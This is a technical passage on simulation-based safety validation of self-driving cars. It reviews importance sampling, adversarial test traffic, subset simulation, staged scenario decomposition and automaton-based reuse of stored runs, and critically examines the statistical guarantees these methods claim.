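Even finding the most likely failure isn't enough to estimate the failure rate. Suppose 10,000 possible drives end in a violation, each with a probability of one in a billion. The total failure probability is one in 100,000, but a perfect search for the most likely failure returns just one of those drives, with its probability of one in a billion. It would return the same result if that drive were the only one that fails. Delecki and colleagues add that falsification methods tend to converge on a single failure and miss the others.

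Guided searches are still valuable because they can expose faults that random runs miss. *When a Verified World Model Still Loses* (Aguilar Martín, 2026) gives a small example from outside driving. A program that worked out hidden positions in a purpose-built game made no errors in a test of 2,000 random play-throughs, but lost every game against a competent opponent. Replacing one random play-through with one by a skilled player exposed the fault.

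Some methods both find failures and estimate their probability. In *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems*, Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2023) fit a statistical model that takes little compute to run to the simulator's results. They use it to predict where failures lie, find the most likely one and estimate the total probability of failure. In *Adversarial RL-Informed Sampling*, Lipkis and Agogino (2023) warn that speeding up the process can make the probabilities misleading, and they use an adversarial learner to guide importance sampling.

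### Training traffic to cause crashes

The best-known use of importance sampling for self-driving cars comes from the University of Michigan. *From the Lab to the Street* (Zhao and Peng, 2017) claimed that the method could reduce testing by a factor of 300 to 100,000, but tested it in only two situations: following another car and reacting to one that cuts in. *Intelligent driving intelligence test for autonomous vehicles with naturalistic and adversarial environment* (Feng, Yan and colleagues, 2021) extended the method to continuous traffic, leaving most vehicles' behaviour natural and making only occasional hostile changes.

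Two years later, Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, trained a neural network to make those changes. Their simulated vehicles normally behave as recorded human drivers do, choosing an acceleration or a lane change every tenth of a second. When a crash becomes possible within about a second, the network sets the probability that the most threatening vehicle makes a dangerous move. The training penalises crashes with large weights, because those contribute most to the variance. Most moments of driving carry no chance of a crash and the network can learn nothing from them, so the researchers removed them from the training data. In the basic experiment, they discarded 99.78 percent of the time steps.

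That experiment used 400-metre drives on a two-lane highway. Feng and colleagues counted the drives needed until the 90 percent confidence interval extended no more than 30 percent either side of the estimated crash rate. They needed 190 million drives with natural traffic and about 91,000 with the trained traffic, 2,100 times fewer. On a physical test track, where a real car reacted to virtual traffic, 156 tests were enough, while natural traffic would have required 25 million.

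Crashes were about 20,000 times more frequent in the trained traffic, so the saving would also have been about 20,000-fold if every crash had carried the same weight. Uneven weights reduced that saving by roughly nine-tenths. The count of 91,000 also excludes the training. But the researchers used the same traffic, without retraining it, to test a second driving model and still needed about a thousand times fewer drives. A developer might therefore be able to reuse trained traffic after a software update, even though the old test results no longer apply.

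A 2,100-fold speed-up would cut Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles to about 131,000, which a thousand real-time simulators could cover in five hours instead of 15 months. Their 11 billion miles would take nine days. Feng and colleagues measured the factor for crashes of all kinds on a simple highway, so it may not hold for deaths in a city. If a similar factor did hold there, a developer could retest every monthly release with whole-system runs, and the premise that such runs can't supply enough evidence at an affordable cost would be false for this safety claim.

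In the same experiments, when the network trained on data from its own current behaviour, the resulting estimate of the crash rate was too low, even though crashes became much more frequent, which looked like progress. Feng and colleagues fixed this by collecting the training data with a separate, unchanging behaviour. They could recognise the error because they had a reliable crash rate from natural traffic, which took about 234 million drives to measure. An analyst who uses importance sampling because plain simulation would take too many runs usually has no such benchmark.

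### What newer tests have added

In October 2026, the Michigan group published a two-part study of a procedure that outside testers could apply to any self-driving car. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes simulated drivers who sometimes fail to notice a neighbouring vehicle. The researchers adjusted how often this happened until the simulated crashes resembled those in official records. The simulation produced 2.93 crashes per million miles, compared with 3.00 on Michigan's roads. This agreement is weak evidence of realism because the researchers tuned the simulation to achieve it.

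In *Part II* (2026), the same researchers drove Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system, through about 3,500 laps of a simulated town and estimated 3.01 crashes per thousand miles, about a thousand times the human rate. The laps also revealed faults that nobody had specified in advance. At one small roundabout, when another vehicle edged in at a particular relative position, the car replanned its path and then stayed stuck. The developers fixed the bug after Liu and colleagues reported it.

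Autoware crashed so often, once every 330 miles, that importance sampling was hardly necessary. Plain simulation would produce 100 crashes, enough for a 10 percent standard error, in about 33,000 miles. That is 1,100 hours of driving at the test area's speed limit of 30 miles per hour, compared with around 936 hours for the study itself. For a car as safe as a human driver, the same precision would take 33 million miles, and the Autoware results don't show how well importance sampling works at such low crash rates.

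Liu and colleagues also bypassed Autoware's perception and gave the software the exact positions of all objects. So their demonstration of whole-system sampling left out a part of the system that learned components make hard to analyse. They name realistic sensor input and realistic human behaviour as the two main gaps between their simulation and the road, and better sampling closes neither. *Towards provable probabilistic safety for scalable embodied AI systems* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2025) also separates sampling error from such gaps, with one error term for the limited number of runs and others for differences between the simulated and the real system and surroundings. Importance sampling and subset simulation reduce only the first term.

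*Test case sampling optimization for safety validation of automated driving systems* (Qian, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reduces the number of tests further. From about 56,000 recorded 15-second driving segments, it selects 118 that cover unusual situations and weights them so that together they resemble ordinary driving. But 118 randomly drawn runs without a failure would only show, at 95 percent confidence, that the failure rate is below about 2.5 percent. Any much stronger claim has to assume that a car that handles one segment safely will also handle similar segments safely.

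### Where better sampling fails

Subset simulation needs a score that falls steadily as a run approaches failure, and some failures occur without any such decline. Suppose again that Follower always fails in one of 9.8 million combinations of conditions and drives normally in all the others. The lowest-scoring runs in the first batch are then near misses unrelated to the fault, and each further level concentrates on similar near misses. Importance sampling does no better, because nobody knows which combination to sample more often.

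Wang and colleagues try to learn the score from data. In a test on misread handwritten digits, the average error of their estimates was 400 to 500 times smaller than that of conventional subset simulation with a tuned score. However, their method learns from labelled examples of failures, and the developer of a very safe car may have none. A falsification search could supply some, but the learned score might then detect only the kinds of failure the search had found.

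Even with a good score, the method can miss a separate failure region. Follower can break the gap rule by coming too close or by falling too far behind. If the 540 closest calls are all cases of coming too close, the later levels start from those drives, and small changes to them may never produce a drive on which Follower falls too far behind. The final estimate would then leave out that kind of failure. Delecki and colleagues address this problem by training a network to choose disturbances from the current state, with a heavy penalty whenever it gives a low probability to a failing run in its training set. They tried it on a balancing pendulum, which can tip too far to either side but has far fewer ways to fail than city traffic. In 200 runs, the trained network produced failures on both sides, while 200 ordinary runs produced none.

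Researchers have made the most measurable progress on the limitation of high dimension. Changing the traffic only at dangerous moments keeps the weight's ratios for all other moments at exactly 1, so a long uneventful stretch adds no variance. On a three-lane highway, Feng and colleagues needed a total of about 18,000 kilometres when each drive was 400 metres long and 45,000 kilometres when each was 25 kilometres long, so drives more than 60 times longer required only about two and a half times the total distance.

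The dangerous moments still have to be recognisable in advance. Liu and colleagues identify them by estimating whether a human driver would crash, so a situation that is easy for people but hard for the software gets no extra testing. Their method also alters only one vehicle at a time, so a crash that requires two other drivers to make rare mistakes at the same instant remains hard to sample.

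## Cutting a long scenario into stages

Better sampling changes which drives the simulator runs, but every drive still begins on the straight road, where Follower rarely has trouble. Yalcinkaya, Torfah and colleagues simulate the straight road separately, then start the intersection runs from the states in which the straight-road runs ended (*Compositional Simulation-Based Analysis of AI-Based Autonomous Systems for Markovian Specifications*, 2023).

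They tested the method on Leader and Follower in Webots, an open-source robot simulator. Both cars have a camera and a target speed of 40 kilometres per hour. Leader steers along a yellow line, while Follower estimates the gap from its camera image and brakes or speeds up to correct it. The distracting object beyond the intersection is a box in one of nine colours, and only black can fool Follower's vision.

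### The algorithm

For this example, the method works as follows:

1. Simulate the straight road many times, with starting positions drawn from the scenario. For each run, record whether Follower kept the gap and the state in which the run ended.
2. Keep the end states in a list, which serves as a sample of the interface distribution.
3. Draw starting states from the list and simulate the left turn, the right turn and the road straight ahead, each as a separate stage.
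4. If the end states have not settled into a stable distribution, go back to the beginning and add more runs.
5. Combine the results of the stages.

The analyst doesn't have to describe in advance how the cars arrive at the intersection, because the first stage produces that information.

The method relies mainly on three procedures, which the analyst adapts to the task. *Evaluate* takes one stage, its list of starting states and an optional limit on simulator steps, then runs the simulations and returns a result and a new list of end states. *Terminate* determines after each evaluation whether to stop, and *finalize* combines the stage results into one answer. In a falsification search, evaluate looks for a violation, terminate stops the search at the first one, and finalize traces a path from the failing stage back to a starting state of the whole scenario. In statistical model checking,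 evaluate estimates each stage's probability of satisfying the rule, terminate stops the analysis once the end states settle, and finalize combines the probabilities.

### Why the rule must be memoryless

Follower keeps the gap over a whole drive exactly when it keeps the gap at every moment, so an analyst can cut the drive anywhere and check the pieces separately. For two stages,

P(drive safe) = P(stage 1 safe) × P(stage 2 safe, given that stage 1 was safe)

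Storing only the end state of each stage isn't enough to check the rule against more than three consecutive slow steps. If a car is slow for the last two steps of one stage and the first two of the next, both stages pass but the drive violates the rule. To catch this, the program would have to store the running count of consecutive slow steps along with the end state, as Pomalapally and colleagues do in their 2026 extension.

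The stored state must also include everything else that affects the next stage. Yalcinkaya and colleagues describe it as six numbers, the two coordinates and the orientation of each car. These don't include speed, although Follower controls the gap by changing its speed. Leader steers with a PID controller, whose output normally depends on accumulated past errors as well as the current one. Unless the simulator restores the speeds and accumulated errors in some other way, a branch can start with both cars in the right place and still differ from the second half of a real drive.

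### Combining the stages

Leader chooses each branch with equal probability, so the combination rule is

p = p₁ × (p_left + p_ahead + p_right) / 3

The table below shows the results of the first case study. The last column is for uniform sampling, which draws the starting conditions at random. The values are almost the same for Halton sampling, which takes the starting conditions from a fixed sequence that covers the range more evenly.

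| Stage | Safe (uniform) | Runs | Safe (Halton) | Runs | Mean steps per run |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Straight road | 1.00 | 76 | 1.00 | 72 | 1,100 |
| Left turn | 0.91 | 187 | 0.90 | 188 | 657 |
| Straight ahead | 0.90 | 70 | 0.93 | 68 | 686 |
| Right turn | 0.88 | 50 | 0.90 | 58 | 868 |
| Stages combined | 0.90 | 383 | 0.91 | 386 | 778 |
| Whole drives | 0.88 | 639 | 0.89 | 698 | 1,796 |

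With uniform sampling, the calculation is 1.00 × (0.91 + 0.90 + 0.88)/3, or 0.90. If nobody knew how often Leader turns each way, finalize could take the lowest branch value instead of the average. This would give 0.88, an estimate for the least favourable mix of turns.

The branch probabilities are correct only for the states in which Follower really arrives. Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025), in *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, make this explicit with an exact rule for systems that an analyst can model with a finite number of states. They summarise each stage by a vector b, which holds the failure probability from each starting state, and a matrix A, which holds the probability of moving from each starting state to each safe end state. Two stages in a row then have the failure probabilities

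b₁ + A₁b₂

Suppose 10 percent of drives fail on the straight road, 60 percent arrive at the next stage with a comfortable gap and 30 percent arrive close to the limit. In that stage, 2 percent of the comfortable arrivals and 20 percent of the close ones fail. The failure probability is 0.10 + 0.60 × 0.02 + 0.30 × 0.20, or 0.172, so 82.8 percent of drives are safe. An analyst who tested the second stage only from comfortable starting states would overestimate the share of safe drives as 0.90 × 0.98, or 88.2 percent.

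The matrix A contains only safe end states, because a drive that has failed can't fail a second time. The pseudocode by Yalcinkaya and colleagues passes the whole list of end states to the next stage without removing the failed runs. If the 10 percent of drives that failed stayed in the list and half of the runs that continued from them failed, the combined estimate would be 79 percent instead of 82.8 percent. This makes no difference in the first case study, since no run failed on the straight road.

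### What the experiments found

For falsification, Yalcinkaya and colleagues ran the staged search and the whole-system search with ten random seeds each. The staged search ran each stage in batches of five, so it could try the next stage before the current one had settled. On average it found a violation in about half as many simulator steps as the whole-system search, and the number of steps varied less between seeds. Halton sampling was faster than uniform sampling. Between 7 and 12 percent of the branch runs failed. This is close to the one-in-nine chance of a black box if all colours are equally likely, so the black box probably caused most of the failures.

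Their first theorem is that the staged search returns the same result as a search over whole drives. According to the proof sketch, a violation in a later stage belongs to some complete failing drive because that stage started from the end state of an earlier run. An analyst can confirm this by replaying the complete drive. But the sketch doesn't show that a staged search with a limited budget will find every failure that a whole-system search would find.

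For statistical model checking, the staged and whole-system analyses both ran until their end states settled. The whole-system analysis took 3.85 times as many simulator steps as the staged analysis with uniform sampling, and 4.18 times as many with Halton sampling. The staged analysis finished in a little over two hours on a four-core processor, while the whole-system analysis took six hours with uniform sampling and more than eight with Halton. The two estimates differed by about 2 percent, according to Yalcinkaya and colleagues' 2024 summary of this work.

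The second case study adds an opening stage in which the cars meet either a wall across half the road or three oil barrels. Leader avoids the obstacles with a laser sensor. Follower has no obstacle avoidance, so it has to copy Leader's path precisely. Yalcinkaya and colleagues loosened the threshold for settling from 0.001 to 0.005 and set a limit of 100 runs. The whole-system analysis reached the limit after an hour and a half without settling, while the staged analysis settled in a little over an hour. With uniform sampling, the staged analysis used 185 short runs, but no more than 63 in any one stage.

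Combining the stages gave estimates of 0.73 with uniform sampling and 0.66 with Halton sampling, compared with 0.69 and 0.61 for whole drives. The staged estimate was higher than the whole-system estimate in all four comparisons. Each difference is small enough to be chance, but all four make the car look safer. These tests are too small to detect a bias of a few percentage points.

### Where the saving comes from

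The 3.85-fold saving in the first case study has two sources. First, the staged analysis used only 76 runs of the straight road to supply starting states for 307 runs through the intersection. Simulating 307 complete drives would have taken about 1.85 times as many steps. Second, the staged analysis stopped earlier, which accounts for the remaining factor of about 2.1. The whole-system analysis simulated 639 drives before its end states settled.

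Stopping earlier also makes the estimate less precise. If all runs were independent, the standard error would be about 2.1 percentage points for the staged estimate and 1.3 for the whole-system one. The staged analysis would need about 2.6 times as many branch runs to match the whole-system precision, which would reduce the saving to about 1.8-fold. Dividing the runs evenly among the branches would raise the saving to about 2.3-fold. The stopping rule instead gave the left turn 187 runs and the right turn 50, although both count equally in the estimate.

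In the second case study, the same calculation gives both methods a standard error of about 4.6 points, so the staged analysis reached similar precision in roughly a third less time. These figures somewhat overstate the staged analysis's precision, because many branch runs share a starting state and so are not fully independent. With uniform sampling, the 105 branch runs in the second case study started from at most eight recorded end states.

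### What the stage results show

A combined result of 0.73 gives a developer little idea of what to fix. The stage results show that Follower kept the gap in 63 percent of the runs with the wall and 94 percent of those with the barrels, so the wall is the main problem. In the first case study, the stage results show that every observed failure occurred after the intersection.

Yalcinkaya and colleagues count this as an advantage over whole-system analysis, which in their experiments gives only the overall probability. But a recorded trace of a whole drive also shows which way Leader turned and when the gap rule failed. An analyst who kept the 639 traces could sort them by branch, about 213 per branch, without running more simulations.

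Splitting lets the analyst add runs at the stage where they would improve the estimate most. In the second case study, that stage is the one with the wall, because its 41 runs account for more than half of the variance in the combined estimate. The analyst could add more of these runs without simulating the rest of the drive again.

### How far the statistical guarantee carries over

The second theorem by Yalcinkaya and colleagues is that the staged method preserves the guarantee of whatever statistical method the analyst uses in each stage. In a two-sentence proof sketch, they treat the stages as independent and conclude that the overall result is correct up to the same statistical error for each stage. But the branch runs depend on the first stage for their starting states, and an error limit for each stage does not by itself give an error limit for the whole drive.

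Older work on splitting provides part of the missing argument. *Unbiased Simulation of Rare Events in Continuous Time* (Hodgson, Johansen and Pollock, 2021) traces the technique to a 1951 paper on particles passing through nuclear shielding. If the system's future depends only on its current state and each stage starts from the surviving end states of the previous one, the product of the stage estimates is unbiased, meaning it is right on average over many repetitions. The size of the error in a single analysis is harder to calculate, especially when the program draws starting states at random from the survivors, as it would for Follower.

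Jegourel, Legay and colleagues (2015), in *Distributed Verification of Rare Properties using Importance Splitting Observers*, use a confidence interval in which the errors of the stages add up. With n runs per stage and a probability γᵢ of passing stage i, the squared relative standard error is at least

(1/n) × Σ (1 − γᵢ)/γᵢ

If a drive has ten stages that are each 99 percent safe, running each stage n times gives a squared relative error of 0.101/n. The whole drive is 90.4 percent safe, and running it n times gives 0.106/n, which is almost the same. Subset simulation saves so much because each of its levels has a low probability. A safe car passes nearly every stage, so the probabilities being multiplied are close to 1 and splitting the drive reduces the error very little.

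An analyst can also bound each stage's failure probability separately and add the bounds to get a bound for the whole scenario. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) explains, for chains of reasoning steps by a language model, that the sum is valid if each bound holds from every correct starting state, not just on average over the starting states used in a separate test.

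The stopping rule is a more serious weakness. A stage ends when the standard error of the mean end state, σ/√n, has almost stopped changing, where σ measures the spread of the end states and n is the number of runs. One more run lowers the standard error by roughly σ/(2n√n), so with a spread of 1 metre and a threshold of 0.001, the stage ends after about 63 runs, whether Follower fails on one drive in ten or one in a million.

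In the second case study, the rule stopped the straight-road stage after eight runs with uniform sampling, all safe. By the formula for clean runs, these show only that the failure probability is below 31 percent at 95 percent confidence. A failure rate of 31 percent would lower the combined estimate from 0.73 to 0.50. The 76 safe runs on the same road in the first case study make such a high rate unlikely, but those runs began from different states.

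Recomputing a confidence interval for the failure estimate after every run, and stopping once it is narrow enough, would not solve the problem. Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues (2024) warn in *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards* that this gives wrong answers more often than the stated confidence allows. It happens even with Clopper–Pearson, the method they recommend when the number of runs is fixed, because the width of the interval depends on the estimate. They describe a sound alternative in which the analyst uses part of the permitted error probability to get a rough estimate, and the rest to calculate how many further runs to make.

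With a fixed number of runs, splitting a scenario doesn't reduce the computation needed to support a strong safety claim. Suppose the analyst wants to show that Follower fails on fewer than one drive in a thousand, which takes 2,995 clean drives. Simulating the straight road 2,995 times and continuing once from each end state takes as much computation as simulating the drives whole. Simulating the straight road fewer times weakens the claim, because all of the failures could occur there. With 76 clean runs of the straight road, the analyst can't claim a failure rate below 3.9 percent, however many branch runs follow.

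Staged analysis saves simulator steps when several claims share a stage. To make the same claim separately for left turns, right turns and drives straight ahead, whole-system analysis needs 2,995 drives of each kind. With the run lengths from the first case study, that is about 16.5 million simulator steps in total. Staged analysis can use one set of 2,995 straight-road runs for all three claims, which reduces the total to about 9.9 million.

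## Reusing runs across scenarios, and rules that depend on history

Follower's intersection runs start from the end states of its straight-road runs. So the stages have to run in order, and the intersection runs are of little use when the car arrives from a roundabout. Staged analysis also works only for memoryless rules. In October 2026, Pomalapally and colleagues published a method that removes both restrictions. They simulate each primitive scenario separately, store the runs, and use them to calculate how often the system would satisfy a rule in composite scenarios that nobody has simulated.

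Their primitives are a straight road (S), an intersection (X), a roundabout (O) and a curve (C). The composite scenario S → X → S, for example, is a straight road, then an intersection, then another straight road.

### Rules as automata

One of the rules they test, 2-Stop, forbids more than one near-stop. A program that checks it doesn't have to remember the whole drive. It only has to know which of four situations the car is in:

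- q₀: the car has not come close to stopping.
- q₁: the car is in its first near-stop.
- q₂: the first near-stop is over.
- q₃: a second near-stop has begun, so the run has broken the rule.

At each time step, the program reads the car's speed and either stays in its current state or moves to another. Once it reaches q₃, it stays there. A program like this is called a *finite automaton*. Without separate states q₁ and q₂, it could not distinguish one long near-stop from two short ones.

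Bollig (2026), in *Runtime Verification*, writes δ(q, σ) for the state that follows q after the observation σ. Applying δ to one observation after another gives a function δ* for whole sequences:

δ*(q, ε) = q and δ*(q, wσ) = δ(δ*(q, w), σ)

where ε is the empty sequence. For a drive that consists of a stage u followed by a stage v, it follows that

δ*(q, uv) = δ*(δ*(q, u), v)

The automaton's state at the end of the first stage therefore contains everything about that stage that is needed to check the rule in the next. For the rule against more than three consecutive slow steps, which Pomalapally and colleagues call Tollgate, the automaton needs five states: zero, one, two or three slow steps in a row, and failure. A car that ends one stage in state "two" therefore breaks the rule if it is slow for the first two steps of the next.

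In effect, the method adds the automaton's state to the car's physical state, so the rule can be checked from the current combined state without looking at the history. In 2024, Yalcinkaya and colleagues named this extension as the next step for staged analysis. *Expressive Temporal Specifications for Reward Monitoring* (2025) proves a similar result for reinforcement learning, which lets a policy without memory pursue a goal that depends on history.

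A finite automaton can't handle every rule. For example, a minimum average speed over a whole trip requires a running total, which an automaton can only store in rounded form. Pomalapally and colleagues also limit the method to safety rules, which a finite run can show to be broken, and co-safety rules, which a finite run can show to be fulfilled. "The car eventually drives fast, then slow, then fast again" is a co-safety rule. They estimate how often a system fulfils such a rule by estimating how often it fulfils the opposite rule and subtracting the result from 1.

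The automaton does not influence the car, so a program can replay a stored run through the automaton from every possible starting state without rerunning the simulation. An intersection run with one near-stop takes the automaton from q₀ to q₂ if the car has not nearly stopped before, and from q₂ to q₃ if it has.

### Chaining stored runs

Suppose that 80 percent of straight-road runs have no near-stop, 18 percent have one and 2 percent have more. In the stored intersection runs, the shares are 70, 25 and 5 percent. For simplicity, assume that no stage ends in the middle of a near-stop. After S → X, the shares are:

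- no near-stop: 0.80 × 0.70 = 0.56
- one near-stop: 0.80 × 0.25 + 0.18 × 0.70 = 0.326
- rule broken: 0.02 + 0.80 × 0.05 + 0.18 × 0.30 = 0.114

So 88.6 percent of drives satisfy the rule. Checking the stages separately and multiplying the results would give 0.98 × 0.95, or 93.1 percent, which is too high because it misses the drives with one near-stop in each stage.

This calculation assumes that cars reach the intersection in the same states in which the stored intersection runs began. But a car that has just come close to stopping probably arrives more slowly than most. Suppose half the stored runs start slow and half start fast, while 80 percent of the cars that have had a near-stop arrive slowly. For those cars, each slow-starting run should count 0.8/0.5 = 1.6 times, and each fast-starting run 0.2/0.5 = 0.4 times. If 60 percent of the slow-starting runs and 80 percent of the fast-starting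 runs have no near-stop, the share without one is 64 percent after weighting, compared with 70 percent before. The share of drives that satisfy the rule falls to 87.5 percent.

These are importance-sampling weights, but here they adapt old runs to a new scenario instead of making failures more common. The general update is

μ′(q′) = Σ_q μ(q) × (1/N_q) × Σᵢ w_q(xᵢ) × [δ*(q, τᵢ) = q′], with w_q(x) = o_q(x) / ι(x)

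Here μ(q) is the share of drives in automaton state q when the stage begins, and N_q is the number of stored runs replayed from q. Run τᵢ begins in physical state xᵢ, and the square bracket is 1 if the run takes the automaton from q to q′ and 0 otherwise. The density ι describes the starting states of the stored runs, and o_q describes the physical states in which drives with automaton state q arrive from the previous stage. The estimate is the sum of μ, after the last stage, over all automaton states in which the rule has not been broken. The denominator in the published formula counts only the runs that go from q to q′. This must be a misprint, because without weights every fraction would equal 1, and the denominator should count all runs replayed from q.

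As in staged analysis, the physical state has to include everything that affects the rest of the drive, so Pomalapally and colleagues assume that the controller acts on the current state alone. A controller that remembers earlier camera images would violate this assumption. The rule's automaton would not help, because it records only the information needed to check the rule.

### Estimating the weights

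Real starting states vary continuously, so the program can't just count slow and fast arrivals. Pomalapally and colleagues use *kernel density estimation*, which places a small bell curve on each recorded state and adds up the curves. The weight is the estimated density of arriving states divided by that of the stored starting states. They expect the method to work for a moderate number of meaningful features, such as speed and heading, but warn that it may fail in high dimensions.

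The general theory supports the warning. *Introduction to Machine Learning* (2024) gives a formula in which the number of samples needed for a squared error of ε in d dimensions grows like (1/ε)^(1 + d/(2r)), where r depends on how smooth the density is. With r = 2, making the squared error ten times smaller takes 100 times as many samples in four dimensions and 10,000 times as many in twelve. Each automaton state also needs its own density of arriving states. If only 2 percent of 1,000 straight-road runs end in a particular automaton state, the density for that state is estimated from 20 points.

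Ratios of two such estimates have a further problem, because bell curves smooth out peaks and fill in valleys. *Variational Weighting for Kernel Density Ratios* (2023) describes a point where the estimate of the numerator is too low and the estimate of the denominator is too high, so both errors make the ratio too low. It also proposes a correction. In a driving scenario, this could happen where most cars arrive in a state from which few stored runs began, and those few runs would then get too little weight.

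*Sampling Bias Compensation for Robust Evaluation of Audio Classification Systems* (Naranjo-Alcazar, Mesaros and colleagues, 2026) uses the same kind of weights to estimate a classifier's accuracy from a biased selection of labelled recordings. The researchers found that kernel density estimates were unstable on the network's 100 features, so they reduced these to eight. Weighting often brought the estimate closer to the true accuracy. But when they chose the recordings at random, so that there was no bias to correct, the kernel weights made estimates from small samples slightly too high. They also divided by the sum of the weights instead of the number of recordings. Doing the same in the update formula would make the shares of the automaton states add up to exactly 1, which they otherwise do only on average.

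### Choices and random orders

In Scenic, a scenario can also contain a random choice between several stages, or a *shuffle*, which runs all of them in random order. For a choice, the estimate is an average weighted by the branch probabilities, as it was for Leader's three turns. For a shuffle of S and X, the estimate is the average of those for S → X and X → S. Three stages have six possible orders and eight have 40,320, but averaging over them takes only arithmetic and no new simulation.

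Computing the average requires the right branch probabilities, which in Scenic can depend on the situation. According to Scenic's *Composing Scenarios*, a choice considers only stages whose preconditions hold. If a program chooses between a driver running a red light, a jaywalker and a parked car, and the current road has no shoulder to park on, the first two each have a probability of one half instead of one third. An analyst who combines stored runs has to work out how often a precondition fails.

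### How accurate the estimates were

Pomalapally and colleagues tested the method in the MetaDrive simulator on the neural driving policy that comes with it. They chose seven composite scenarios and four rules, which makes 28 pairs. 2-Stop and Tollgate are safety rules. The co-safety rules are V-Shaped, which requires the car to drive fast, then slow, then fast, and Sustained, which requires a large steering input for three consecutive steps. Nobody had trained the policy to follow these rules, so a low probability of satisfying them doesn't mean it drives badly.

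For comparison, they simulated each composite scenario 1,000 times as a whole. The combined estimates used 1,000 runs of each primitive. The table gives both estimates for Tollgate and, for the other rules, the combined estimate minus the whole-scenario estimate.

| Scenario | Tollgate, whole runs | Tollgate, combined | Tollgate gap | 2-Stop gap | V-Shaped gap | Sustained gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
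| S → X | 0.675 | 0.707 | +0.032 | +0.006 | −0.025 | −0.038 |
| S → X → S | 0.652 | 0.690 | +0.038 | +0.070 | −0.041 | −0.080 |
| S → O → C | 0.431 | 0.474 | +0.043 | +0.062 | +0.021 | +0.033 |
| C → S → X → S | 0.567 | 0.621 | +0.054 | +0.078 | −0.053 | −0.057 |
| C → X → S → X → C | 0.382 | 0.382 | 0.000 | +0.030 | +0.043 | +0.031 |
| S → choice of C, X, O | 0.980 | 0.958 | −0.022 | −0.026 | +0.029 | −0.017 |
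| S → shuffle of C, X, O | 0.915 | 0.894 | −0.021 | −0.014 | −0.015 | +0.116 |

The gaps average 0.039 in size across all 28 pairs. Pomalapally and colleagues describe the agreement as close, with one exception, the gap of 0.116 for Sustained in the shuffled scenario. But several other gaps are also too large to be sampling noise. If each estimate were as precise as one from 1,000 independent runs, the gap between two probabilities near 0.6 would have a standard error of about 0.022. We would then expect fewer than one gap above 0.05 among the 28 pairs, but the table has eight. The combined estimates are probably noisier than this because their weights are uneven, which could explain some of the excess.

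More runs should shrink any gap that comes from noise. But in a later test with about 12,000 stored runs and 1,618 whole runs, the Sustained gap grew from 0.080 to 0.103 for S → X → S and from 0.038 to 0.072 for S → X. So at least part of the gap is systematic error.

The errors mostly make the car look safer than it does in whole runs. This is true of nine of the ten estimates for plain sequences (five for each of the two safety rules), and the tenth agrees almost exactly with the whole runs. Staged analysis of Leader and Follower also gave a higher estimate than whole drives in all four comparisons.

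Pomalapally and colleagues attribute the gap of 0.116 to the starting states. The weights can correct for a mismatch only if the stored runs cover the states in which cars arrive, so the researchers varied the intersections, speeds and headings from which the stored runs began. This makes it more likely that some stored runs will fit any given scenario, but leaves fewer that fit each one well.

The results for the choice and the shuffle are hard to reconcile with the rest of the table. If X follows S in a third of the drives, and those drives satisfy Tollgate with probability 0.675, the probability for the whole scenario can't exceed (0.675 + 1 + 1)/3, or 0.892. The whole-run estimates are 0.980 for the choice and 0.915 for the shuffle. Scenic's preconditions might explain the estimate for the choice, but a shuffle always runs all three stages. The two scenarios also ran much more slowly,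 with only 216 or 312 stored runs produced in 15 minutes, compared with more than 12,000 for the plain sequences. They probably used different versions of the primitives. If so, the experiment doesn't show a single set of stored runs serving all seven scenarios.

### Fifteen minutes of simulation

In a second experiment, Pomalapally and colleagues simulated each composite scenario on the whole system for 15 minutes and each primitive separately for 15 minutes. The primitives produced 14.6 times as many runs on average. For C → S → X → S, there were 14,871 stored primitive runs and 753 whole-system runs. But the stored runs are shorter, and a scenario with three different primitives drew on 45 minutes of simulation instead of 15.

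They then measured how far each result was from the same method's earlier estimate from 1,000 runs. The mean deviation was 0.029 for the combined estimates and 0.039 for the whole runs. This comparison can't detect bias, because a method that was always wrong by the same amount would have a deviation of zero.

Both methods can also be compared with the 1,000 whole runs using the published figures, and their mean deviation is the same, 0.039. The 15-minute whole runs were closer on the 20 pairs with plain sequences (0.019 compared with 0.038). The combined estimates were closer on the eight pairs with a choice or a shuffle (0.040 compared with 0.089), because 15 minutes had produced only 49 or 20 whole runs for those pairs.

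Pomalapally and colleagues extended the budget to an hour for those eight pairs. The estimates from whole runs still differed from their reference by 0.063 on average, and the combined estimates differed from theirs by 0.029. The most striking case is V-Shaped in the shuffled scenario, where 76 whole runs gave 0.513 and the 1,000-run reference is 0.325. At the reference rate, about 25 of the 76 runs should have fulfilled the rule, but 39 did, a difference of three and a half standard errors. A sample of 76 should rarely be that far off, so the small sample is probably not the whole explanation, and the runs from the timed test may have differed from the reference runs in some other way.

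Finally, Pomalapally and colleagues gave both methods the same total computation by dividing 15 minutes among the four primitives, 225 seconds each. The mean deviations from each method's own reference were then nearly the same, at 0.038 for the combined estimates and 0.039 for the whole runs. They conclude that the main benefit comes from reusing the stored runs.

In this last test, one set of stored runs that took 15 minutes was used for all five plain sequences, while the whole runs took 75 minutes. But the combined estimates differed from the whole-run reference by 0.038 on average, the same as with four times as many stored runs, so most of that error must be systematic. Spending the 15 minutes on whole runs instead, three minutes for each sequence, would have given a mean deviation of about 0.03 from binomial sampling error, so reuse across five scenarios was not enough to make up for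 the bias.

### What decomposition saves

As with staged analysis, splitting a single scenario saves almost no simulated time for a strong safety claim. Suppose a drive has k equally long stages, which the car passes with probabilities r₁ to r_k, and the analyst simulates each stage m times without a failure. The probability of such a clean record is

r₁ᵐ × r₂ᵐ × … × r_kᵐ = Rᵐ

where R is the probability of passing the whole drive. This is also the probability of m clean runs of the whole drive, so both records support the same lower confidence bound, a^(1/m) at confidence 1 − a. Each stage run takes a kth of the time and there are k times as many of them, so the total simulated time is the same as well.

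*Certified computation of Buehler confidence limits for system reliability* (Li, 2026) derives this bound for systems that work only if every component works. If some components have been tested more than others, m is the smallest number of tests. With six clean tests of one component and eight of another, the system's reliability is at least 0.1^(1/6), or 0.681, at 90 percent confidence.

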